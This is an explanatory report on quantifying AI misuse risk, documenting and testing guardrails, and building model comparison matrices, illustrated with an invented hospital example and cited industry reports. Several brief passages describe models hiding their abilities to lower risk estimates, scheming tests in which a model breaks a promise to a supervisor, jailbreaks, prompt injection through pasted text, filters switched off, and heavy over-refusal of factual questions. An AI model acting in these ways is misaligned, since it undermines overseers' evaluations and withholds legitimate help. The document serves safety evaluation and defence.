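For example, suppose ten criminal groups each attempt five cyberattacks a year. An attack has three steps with success rates of 50%, 40% and 20%, so 4% of attempts succeed. That makes two successful attacks a year, and if each does $1 million of damage, the expected total is $2 million. The groups then start using an AI model that lets each of them make ten attempts and raises the success rate of the last step to 40%. Now eight attacks succeed and the expected damage is $8 million, of which the AI model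 accounts for $6 million. (These numbers are invented.)

In a real assessment, the figures for risk without AI come mainly from historical rates, incident reports and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues choose a benchmark and ask experts how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to a model could develop a certain type of malware, if a given benchmark task were the hardest the model could solve. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Staff can then look up the estimate that corresponds to a new model's benchmark score.

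Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers as a group and can revise them. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges (a Monte Carlo simulation) to produce a range of possible damage. The developer can compare the result, such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year", directly with its risk tolerance. Aviation has long used such limits. The US regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours.

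Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage does not rise, that is a reason to revise the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks, using nine risk models by Ziosi and colleagues' count. It links scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench, to expected annual losses. The estimates only go up to an AI that has mastered the selected tasks on both tests. Beyond that point, a dangerous model and a much more dangerous one would get the same scores, so the experts have to repeat the process with harder tasks.

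*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also uses Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked events in which evidence about one event changes the probabilities of others. It lists benchmarks that could supply the evidence, including one with over 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Murray and colleagues avoid such tests because experts would have to combine many small answers to estimate a single step of an attack.

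The main burden is the experts' time, since one risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question. Murray and colleagues therefore tried using a language model to play five cybersecurity experts. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups, which is encouraging but not enough to justify replacing people. To test whether a human reviewer was paying attention, they also secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent him. He objected to all three, but they tested only one person.

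The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in its method. The method favours familiar kinds of attack and probably underestimates rare, extreme losses. Experts estimate how AI changes the number of attackers and their chance of success, but the method does not model the link between the two, even though a better chance of success would probably attract more attackers. It also depends on accurate test results, so if a model hid its abilities or testers failed to bring them out, every estimate would be too low.

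Cyberattacks are the easiest risk to score because there are many past incidents and the harm is mostly financial. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks gives only an upper limit on how common they have been. For the risk of an AI system escaping human control, there is no pre-AI rate to use as a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues add that discrimination and harm to human rights are difficult to express as estimates, and that a numerical score can create a false sense of precision. For these risks, it is more honest to give a written scenario with a wide range and the names of the people who estimated it than to give a single figure.

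### Thresholds in place of scores

Most frontier developers avoid the calculation by relying on thresholds for what a model can do. These are easier to apply than a damage estimate and leave less room for argument just before a launch. But Murray and colleagues point out that risk also depends on who would misuse the model, whom they would target and how the harm would come about. When there is too little data for a quantitative risk model, there is usually also too little to show how much harm a threshold would prevent.

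A threshold also needs a safety margin. The EU Code requires one that allows for later improvements in a model's capabilities, tests that miss some of what it can do, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave the margin out.

The number of test questions affects how confidently the hospital can accept the risk. Model A gave 10 dangerous answers to 500 questions, a rate of 2%, but with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. At 3.6%, a filter that catches exactly 90% of dangerous answers would let 360 a year reach patients, which is above the tolerance of 300. If the group asked 2,500 questions and still found a rate of 2%, the upper end of the range would fall to about 2.6%. At that rate, roughly 260 dangerous answers a year would reach patients, so the group could accept the risk with much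 more confidence.

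## How is a guardrail framework documented and tested?

The 90% catch rate in the invented hospital group's risk register comes from tests in its guardrail framework. The framework also shows how many safe answers the filter blocks by mistake, a figure missing from the register.

### Where guardrails act

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. This protection is part of the model, so it works wherever the model runs, but the model will sometimes answer a question it should refuse or refuse one it should answer. Model A, for example, refused 3% of the hospital's legitimate questions.

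Filters are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes three for its image generator. One checks the written request before generation starts, another checks any uploaded picture, and the third checks the finished image before the user sees it. Filters are easier to update than a model, but harmful and harmless material can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter strict enough to stop every question about such toxins would also block work on new drugs like captopril.

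Limits on tools and permissions work without anyone having to recognise harm. If the hospital's assistant can't access prescription records, it can't change a prescription, whatever a patient types. Access rules determine who may use which version of a model. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) states that staff manually vet users before exempting them from the company's classifiers, which are AI filters that sort text into harmful and harmless.

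Monitoring finds problems after they happen, and incident response determines who deals with them and how quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained a key that let them use its models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out, but the route had been open for several weeks. A framework should record both how long a problem existed before it was discovered and how long it then took to contain, because a fast response does little good if nobody notices the problem.

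Two models from the same company can have different layers of safeguards. In February, Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4.6 with real-time classifiers, rewards for outsiders who reported weaknesses, and controls against theft. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 had a shorter list that included refusal training and a channel for reporting vulnerabilities. A buyer who reads about "Anthropic's safeguards" therefore needs to check which model they apply to.

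### Matching guardrails to risks

The hospital group's table might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Risk | Main guardrail | Second guardrail | What neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A gets a dose wrong | Reply filter | Pharmacists read a sample of replies | Doses for children |
| The medicines list is out of date | Weekly check by the pharmacy | None | Changes since the last check |
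| Text pasted by a patient contains hidden instructions | No access to records or email | Reply filter | Bad advice that isn't about doses |
| A patient gets no answer | Phone number of the on-call pharmacist | Weekly count of blocked replies | Nights with no pharmacist on call |
| The assistant misreads a question in Polish | None | None | The whole risk |

The last row is the most useful because it shows a risk with no guardrail, which a list of guardrails alone would not reveal. The reply filter appears in two rows, so if it fails, the group loses protection against both risks.

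The last column shows what still needs a decision. For children's doses, the group can extend the filter, keep questions about children away from the assistant, or ask someone with enough authority to accept the risk.

### The record for one guardrail

Each guardrail in the table needs its own record. This invented one is for the reply filter after its retest.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop replies that contain a dangerous dose (risk MED-01) |
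| Method | Compares each dose in a reply with the approved medicines list |
| Coverage | Every reply to patients on the website and in the phone app |
| Exclusions | Children's doses, replies in Polish, the staff test page |
| Dangerous answers missed | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Safe answers blocked | 20 of 500 (4%) |
| Owner | Head of pharmacy |
| Last test | 3 November 2026, filter version 2, on new questions |
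| Failure behaviour | If the filter stops, patients see the pharmacy's phone number and no reply |
| Retest when | The model, the instructions or the medicines list changes |

Failure behaviour is easy to forget because it matters only when something breaks. A system that "fails closed", as this one does, blocks everything when it breaks, while one that "fails open" lets everything through. An emergency exit should fail open, but a filter on drug doses should usually fail closed, even though patients will then get no answers until someone repairs it. Testers should switch the filter off and see what happens, because the record may describe what the designers intended rather than what the software does.

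An exclusion may be reasonable, but it needs a reason, an approver and an end date. Here the staff test page bypasses the filter so pharmacists can see Model A's raw answers. An auditor would ask whether patients can reach that page and whether the group still logs its use.

The test date matters when a company reuses a guardrail with a new model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes safeguards that build on the same foundations as the previous version's, with additions. Reuse saves work, but like any other finding, error rates measured with the old model may no longer hold for the new one.

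### What the filter blocks by mistake

For the first filter test, the hospital's testers collected 200 dangerous answers, ten from the dosing test and 190 that pharmacists wrote to resemble them. The filter caught 160, or 80%. The testers also ran it on 500 safe answers, and it blocked 20, or 4%.

The filter misses 20% of dangerous answers and wrongly blocks only 4% of safe ones, but most of the answers it blocks are safe because safe answers are far more common. Out of 100,000 answers a year, Model A gives about 2,000 dangerous ones and 98,000 safe ones. The filter blocks 1,600 of the dangerous answers and 3,920 of the safe ones, so only 29% of the 5,520 blocked answers are dangerous.

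| Answers a year | First filter | Filter with brand names |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers caught | 1,600 | 1,800 |
| Dangerous answers that reach patients | 400 | 200 |
| Safe answers blocked | 3,920 | 3,920 |
| Share of blocked answers that were dangerous | 29% | 31% |

The last row is the filter's precision, and its recall is the share of dangerous answers that it catches. Precision depends on how common dangerous answers are. In the first test, 89% of the blocked answers were dangerous (160 out of 180) because the testers had deliberately included many dangerous ones. In real use, the same filter's precision is 29%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 89% test result, but the hospital would never see that precision in practice.

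Whether 3,920 wrongly blocked answers are acceptable depends on what patients get instead. The improved filter would block about 16 answers a day, five of them dangerous and 11 safe. One pharmacist could probably check those and send the safe ones to patients. If patients see only an error message, the filter makes them more likely to guess a dose.

The sample is also small. The improved filter caught 180 of 200 dangerous answers, but its true catch rate could plausibly be between about 85% and 94%. The group's rule requires at least 85% for Model A, so the low end of that range barely meets it. The 190 answers written by pharmacists are another weakness, because they may be more obviously wrong than the mistakes a model makes by itself.

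### OpenAI's card for a child-safety classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a single guardrail, a classifier that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material. Platforms already detect known images by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints, so the classifier is for new images, which have no fingerprint on file. The card has sections on definitions, training data, tests before and during use, performance by demographic group, the choice of the released version, intended uses and known limitations. These sections closely match the fields in the hospital's record.

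Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. A flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse, which is consistent with that estimate. In a hypothetical case where the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520, including the same 100, so precision would rise from 10% to 19%. This spares human reviewers many needless checks, but neither figure shows how many abusive images both tools missed.

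Three companies tested the classifier before its release, but their results measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags were new abuse material, which is a measure of precision. SafetyKit found that it detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which is recall for one type of image. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier. Listing all three figures as "accuracy" in a framework would hide these differences.

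The card also breaks the results down by group. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal flagged 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Its miss rate for images of Black children was therefore roughly two and a half to four times as high. If the test images are typical, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. An overall catch rate would not have shown this gap, just as the hospital's 80% figure did not show the filter's trouble with brand names.

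ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes other limits that OpenAI acknowledges. The classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video, so a platform that hosts mostly video would need to run its own tests before relying on it. The card also explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, for the same reason as at the hospital.

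Rodriguez and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, who helped write the original model card proposal, think companies withhold such figures partly because they fear criticism or legal liability. No other developer of these classifiers publishes a card, so OpenAI's 61.3% attracts attention while a competitor's worse figure may stay secret. But Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* warns that without error rates, safety teams set thresholds incorrectly, put reviewers in the wrong places and sometimes abandon their tools.

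The praise for OpenAI's card comes partly from people close to the project. ROOST, a group that makes free safety tools, worked with OpenAI to connect the classifier to one of its tools, and Camille François of ROOST is one of Rodriguez's co-authors. Their case for publishing error rates doesn't depend on that connection, but the figures come from OpenAI and its partners, and OpenAI calls in the card for shared, independent testing.

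### Why two filters may be no better than one

Suppose the hospital buys a much better filter that misses only 5% of dangerous answers, then adds another that also misses 5%. If the two filters' misses are independent, 0.25% of dangerous answers would get past both, so five of Model A's 2,000 dangerous answers a year would reach patients.

That calculation is correct only if the filters fail independently, meaning that the second filter is no more likely to miss an answer the first missed than any other answer. In general, the combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of its misses that the second also misses.

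| Share of the first filter's misses that the second also misses | Combined miss rate | Dangerous answers that reach patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 5 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 50 |
| 100% | 5% | 100 |

Filters often share weaknesses. If two filters check doses against the same medicines list, an error in the list will get past both. Two filters trained on the same examples will probably struggle with the same unusual wording. A tired pharmacist who reads replies without the list is less accurate than either filter, but may add more protection than a second filter because a person makes different mistakes.

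The framework should therefore give each layer's catch rate alone, the combined rate, and how much each layer adds to the others. Measuring this takes a lot of data. In a test with 200 dangerous answers, the first filter would miss only about ten, far too few to judge the second. To be 95% confident that the combined miss rate is below 0.25%, testers would need to run about 1,200 dangerous answers and have none get past both filters.

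Layers can also make detection worse if both must flag a problem before anyone acts. If two monitors each catch 95% of problems independently, and staff see an alert only when both raise one, staff will see about 90% of problems. Companies accept this because the second check removes false alarms. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, describes such a trade-off in Anthropic's monitoring of how its own staff use its models. A second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers review only about 50 cases a week by hand, so they could not keep up without a step like this.

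### Five steps from the UK AI Security Institute

Good test results do not settle whether the guardrails are sufficient together. In *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, proposes a procedure for assessing this. The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, including which harms they should prevent, who might try to cause those harms and its own assumptions. It then describes the full set of safeguards, gathers evidence that they work and documents the weaknesses of that evidence. Finally, it plans how to reassess the safeguards after release and explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

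The principles concern deliberate misuse, but most of the steps also suit the hospital, which requires that no more than 300 dangerous answers a year reach patients. The risk table lists the full set of safeguards, and the filter tests provide the evidence. The retest conditions are a start on the plan for later checks. The justification would have to explain why the group accepts a catch rate that could be as low as 85%.

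A developer that begins with its existing filters may ask only whether they work as designed, while beginning with the harm forces it to ask what else could cause that harm. But the procedure still relies on the developer's own description of where the safeguards run, which can be wrong.

### Working well and working everywhere

Financial auditors test both the design and the operation of a control. They first ask whether it would prevent the problem if it worked as intended, then check whether it did work in every place and throughout the audit period. For example, a retailer may have a sound rule that two people count the till each night, but one branch may not have followed it since March.

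Most of the evidence in a guardrail framework concerns design. The hospital's tests show that the filter catches 90% of the dangerous answers that pass through it. Suppose 10% of patients use the phone app and a programming error makes the app skip the filter. Model A would give those patients about 200 dangerous answers a year, all unfiltered, and the filter would miss another 180 on the website. The filter would then catch only 81% of dangerous answers overall (90% of the 90% that pass through it). About 380 would reach patients, well above the limit of 300, even though every test result in the framework was accurate.

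Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure of this kind in its August *Risk Report* (2026). In May 2025, the company first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, from then until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening that could stop even someone seeking a known type of chemical or biological weapon.

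The cause was a software flag intended only for internal use. It disabled both the filter and the monitoring, which had looked like separate layers, by switching off blocking and logging. The traffic therefore never reached any review process. Because there were no alerts to check, the investigators had to go back to the raw transcripts to find the problem.

Anthropic then had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message people had sent during those 11 months for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same platforms, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very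 unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The conclusion is plausible, but it depends on how well Sonnet 5 searched. Staff read 92 transcripts out of a very large number, and reading flagged transcripts can't reveal what the search missed. An auditor would want to see the same search run on conversations already known to be harmful, to find out what share it flags.

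The review also led Anthropic to raise its February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low but not negligible" to low. The February report listed the classifiers and the manual vetting of exempt users among the protections, but the classifiers were still off for contractors at the time, and Anthropic had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. It changed the rating because the residual risk had depended partly on a guardrail that was not running everywhere. Mowshowitz points out that the ratings have no strict definitions, which makes the change hard to interpret.

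Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This may be the most important finding, because a company that overlooks one gap for 11 months has probably overlooked others. Mowshowitz cites another case, in which models in an evaluation had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times. Anthropic noticed this only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable about its safeguards, so Anthropic's disclosure is not evidence that its controls are worse than theirs.

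To test whether the filter is working, an auditor first lists every route to the model, including test pages, contractor sites and old versions of an app. The auditor then uses each route to send a harmless test message that the filter should block, and checks that it does. This would take the hospital an afternoon. The hospital should repeat the check after every software update, because an update can stop the filter from working on a route that passed earlier.

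Comparing the number of answers produced with the number checked is a useful second check. If Model A produced 100,000 answers and the filter checked 90,000, then 10,000 bypassed it, and someone has to find out how. The two counts must come from separate systems. At Anthropic, the flag that turned off the filter also turned off the logs, so a count based on those logs would have shown nothing wrong. The hospital could take its total from the bill for Model A, since the developer will charge for every answer whether or not the filter checked it.

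## How does a comparison matrix set several models side by side?

The invented hospital group could build a guardrail framework around any of its three models, so it needs a way to choose among them. A comparison matrix usually puts the models in columns and the measures in rows. Buyers use it to pick a model, and developers use it to see whether a new model is safer or more dangerous than the last.

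### What goes in each cell

Each cell in the matrix should give the result, the number of test questions, the uncertainty and the date. A figure of "2%" alone could mean one dangerous answer out of 50 or 200 out of 10,000, and it could describe a version that the developer has since replaced.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, publishes matrices with most of these details. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a model from the Chinese company Z.ai with four others. The table shows four of the nine rows in that assessment's matrix, in percentages.

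| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | No result | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
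| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

The figure after each ± is a standard error, which shows how far chance alone would typically move the score. GLM-5.2 scores half a point higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, but chance could easily produce that gap because each score has a standard error of two points. The 19-point gap between them on PortBench is much too large to be due to chance.

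CAISI marks the missing DeepSeek result and the one it estimated from a subset of the tasks. Without these labels, readers could easily mistake a blank cell for a zero or a pass, and an estimate for a measurement.

A matrix should also state whether a higher or lower score is safer in each row. CAISI's table compares capabilities, so it highlights the highest score in every row, including the one for ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns software flaws into working attacks. A security company might want that ability, but a release committee would treat it as a danger.

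Before anyone sees the results, the committee should set a pass mark for each measure that could decide the outcome. Many matrices colour the cells, for example green for a pass, yellow for a result near the limit and red for a fail. Colours and grades are quick to read, but they exaggerate small differences at a boundary. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* grades 17 models on criteria such as respect for human rights. In its preliminary results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets an A for a score of 81 and Claude Opus 4.6 gets a B for 79. Each cell should show the number beside the colour so that readers can see how close the result was.

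Results with and without guardrails need separate rows or columns. Anthropic releases one model as both Claude Fable 5.1, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser ones for vetted users. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Anthropic put both in the same benchmark table. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. If the table had shown only Fable, readers could have mistaken the effect of the safeguards for a lack of skill. The result without safeguards also shows what someone could do with the model after bypassing them.

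### Conditions for a fair comparison

Two results are comparable only if the testers treated both models alike. For the hospital group, this means six things.

| Condition | What the hospital's testers do |
|---|---|
| Exact versions | Record each model's full version name and the company that runs it |
| Same prompts and tools | Use the same questions, instructions and medicines list |
| Same effort setting | Give each model the same allowance for reasoning before it answers |
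| Same safeguards | Test all three without the reply filter, then all three with it |
| Same grader | Have the same pharmacists mark every answer without knowing which model wrote it |
| Equal attempts to draw out abilities | Spend as long looking for instructions that suit Model B as for Model A |

Giving every model the same prompt can put some of them at a disadvantage. CAISI ran its three mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The best and worst of the five models were less than four points apart on each test, so the wording of the prompt affected scores more than the choice of model did.

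When OpenAI (2025) compared its models with Anthropic's, one test required a model to act as a maths tutor and resist students' tricks for getting the answer. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", an extra layer of instructions that Claude models lack, so OpenAI left it out to keep the comparison direct. With the message included, its o3 model scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. The identical setup was fair to Claude but understated how well OpenAI's models would work for a customer who used the feature. A buyer should therefore ask for two results per model, one from a shared setup and one from the best setup the testers could find in a fixed time.

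CAISI puts the same effort into attacking each model but may use different attacks. It tries 31 public attacks on each model, uses a separate set of tasks to choose the most successful one, and then measures how often that attack works. Using a single attack on every model would favour any model whose developer had already trained against it.

A higher effort setting does not always make a model safer. On the tutor test, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off did much better than Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. In OpenAI's scheming tests, which look for lying and other deceptive behaviour, Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than with it off. If models are compared at different settings, readers can't tell whether the model or the setting explains the result.

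Using the same grader for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. OpenAI used an automatic grader to judge how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In one prompt, a landlord who disliked certain groups asked what to tell prospective tenants. Claude Sonnet 4 refused bluntly and passed. Claude Opus 4 told the landlord to apply the same lawful criteria to everyone, and the grader marked this as a failure. Such errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grader errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models. People should therefore re-mark a sample of answers from every model, since checking only one would not reveal a bias against another.

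These conditions are hard to meet when the figures come from different testers. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' reports or from public leaderboards. CAISI ran all the models itself, and warns that its scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, software and limits on text. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that its setup was working. A matrix that includes other testers' figures should at least mark them.

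### A new model against its predecessors

Developers can control most of these conditions when they compare a new model with their own earlier ones. Anthropic (2026) made such a comparison in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. According to *Section 8*, an online digest of the card, Mythos Preview responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate therefore roughly tripled, from 0.73% to 2.16%. But the new model wrongly refused only 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6.

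Almost all of the increase in failures came from requests about illegal or controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. That category was new in this card. Both models were tested on it, so the comparison between them is fair, but the 97.84% can't be fairly compared with an overall figure from an older card.

The release committee uses these comparisons to decide whether something has become worse and needs a fix or an extra guardrail. Mythos 5.1, for example, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that safety instructions in its chat service's system prompt improved the results. A business building a product on the model would have to write and test its own instructions.

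Developers also judge a new model's overall risk by comparing it with a predecessor. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reasoned that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had rated a very low alignment risk, and showed no new worrying tendencies. This saves work, but an error in the old rating carries over to the new model. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk from very low to low, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A developer that changes a reference model's rating should review every conclusion that relied on the old one.

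### When two developers test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards so that filters would not interfere with the tests.

In a test where no model could look anything up, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of factual questions. On questions about real people, o3 refused far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more facts. In a separate quiz, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so the Claude models made fewer mistakes there mainly because they attempted fewer questions. A matrix that listed errors but not refusals would have made the Claude models look much more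 accurate.

OpenAI tested each model 100 times in each of 13 scheming scenarios. In one, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then finds that using it would achieve a much better result. OpenAI found almost no overall difference between its own models and the Claude models. However, its staff had designed nearly all the scenarios to catch OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, so the Claude models may have had weaknesses that nobody had looked for.

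Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. None of the models appeared seriously misaligned.

VentureBeat reports that the companies hoped the exercise would help businesses choose models, but OpenAI warned against "sweeping claims" and was not aiming for exact comparisons. The results were most useful to the developers, who could use them to decide what to fix next. OpenAI, for instance, found that Anthropic's results broadly supported its existing plans to reduce help with misuse.

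### Government comparisons

CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, mainly for the US government. Its 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* links this evaluation to President Trump's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. In 2026, CAISI put the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models.

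CAISI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to get a single measure of how far apart models are. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. The method can place models on one scale even if they attempted different tasks, but a score from few tasks is less certain. CAISI gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 a wider range for hacking ability than other models because the estimate came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

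Reporting safeguard results separately can change how a buyer views a capable model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks step by step. Anyone can also download the model and remove its safeguards, so CAISI's tests show only how easily it can be misused through prompts.

Federal buyers are one audience for these comparisons. NIST describes an agreement for CAISI to support evaluations when the government buys AI through the General Services Administration. Outside buyers can use the results to check a developer's claims. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test that CAISI keeps private. CAISI is not neutral, because it is an American agency comparing American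 and Chinese products, and this is a good reason for it to publish its settings in such detail. The tables don't cover medicine doses, so they still wouldn't give the hospital group that information.

### Grades and risk zones

A buyer with no testing staff may prefer a grade. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, rates chat systems as Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good or Excellent, both overall and for each of twelve hazards. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. Keeping the official prompts private makes it harder for developers to train on them. A set of AI models then flags responses that break the rules.

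The grades depend on the share of responses that break the rules, but according to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, they are generally relative to two reference systems. A hospital therefore could not convert a grade of "Good" into a number of harmed patients. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned Good or Very Good in ordinary use, but that every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts. A buyer could reasonably use the grades to draw up a shortlist if it also asks for the jailbreak results.

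Shanghai AI Laboratory attaches a decision to each rating. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested 18 models, most of them identified by exact version, and sorted the results into three zones:

- **Green** means routine release with continuous monitoring.
- **Yellow** means stronger mitigations and controlled release.
- **Red** means that the developer should suspend development or release.

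No model reached the red zone. All stayed in the green zone for hacking, and most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. This is a much weaker finding than a test result that places a model in the yellow zone, so a matrix should mark the two differently.

The zones are meant for developers deciding how to release a model, though the laboratory cannot make another company suspend one. They are less useful to buyers, because the overview table rates each risk for the whole group of models, with no column for each model. A later edition by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) covers 13 newer models. Its overview table has no zones and uses orange to mark risks the researchers had updated. A reader who knew only the first edition could mistake the orange for a warning,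 so every coloured matrix needs a key.

### Tools that compare model cards

Some tools collect developers' published figures in one place. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the documentation of 28 models from nine developers into digital trading cards, with a button for comparing them. It also lets users look for gaps in what each developer reports. Such a tool can help researchers decide what to test and buyers decide what to ask a supplier.

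The matrix is much less suitable for picking the safest model. Its figures come from documents by different developers, who may have used different prompts, settings and graders, and presenting the figures in the same format does not make them comparable. A missing result is often a more reliable finding than a reported figure, because a buyer can ask the developer why it is missing.

### The hospital's matrix

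The hospital group has run all the tests itself, so it can meet the conditions for a fair comparison. This invented matrix dates from October 2026 and uses the first version of the reply filter, before the pharmacy added brand names. Each model answered the same 500 questions, and the brackets show the plausible range for the true rate. The group tolerates up to 300 dangerous answers a year, and it has also agreed in advance that no more than 10% of proper questions may go without an immediate answer.

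| Measure (lower is better) | Limit | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answers, no filter | None set | 10 of 500: 2% (1.0–3.6%) | 15 of 500: 3% (1.7–4.9%) | 5 of 500: 1% (0.3–2.3%) |
| Proper questions refused, no filter | None set | 15 of 500: 3% (1.7–4.9%) | 10 of 500: 2% (1.0–3.6%) | 60 of 500: 12% (9.3–15.2%) |
| Dangerous answers reaching patients a year, with filter | 300 | 400: fail | 600: fail | 200: pass |
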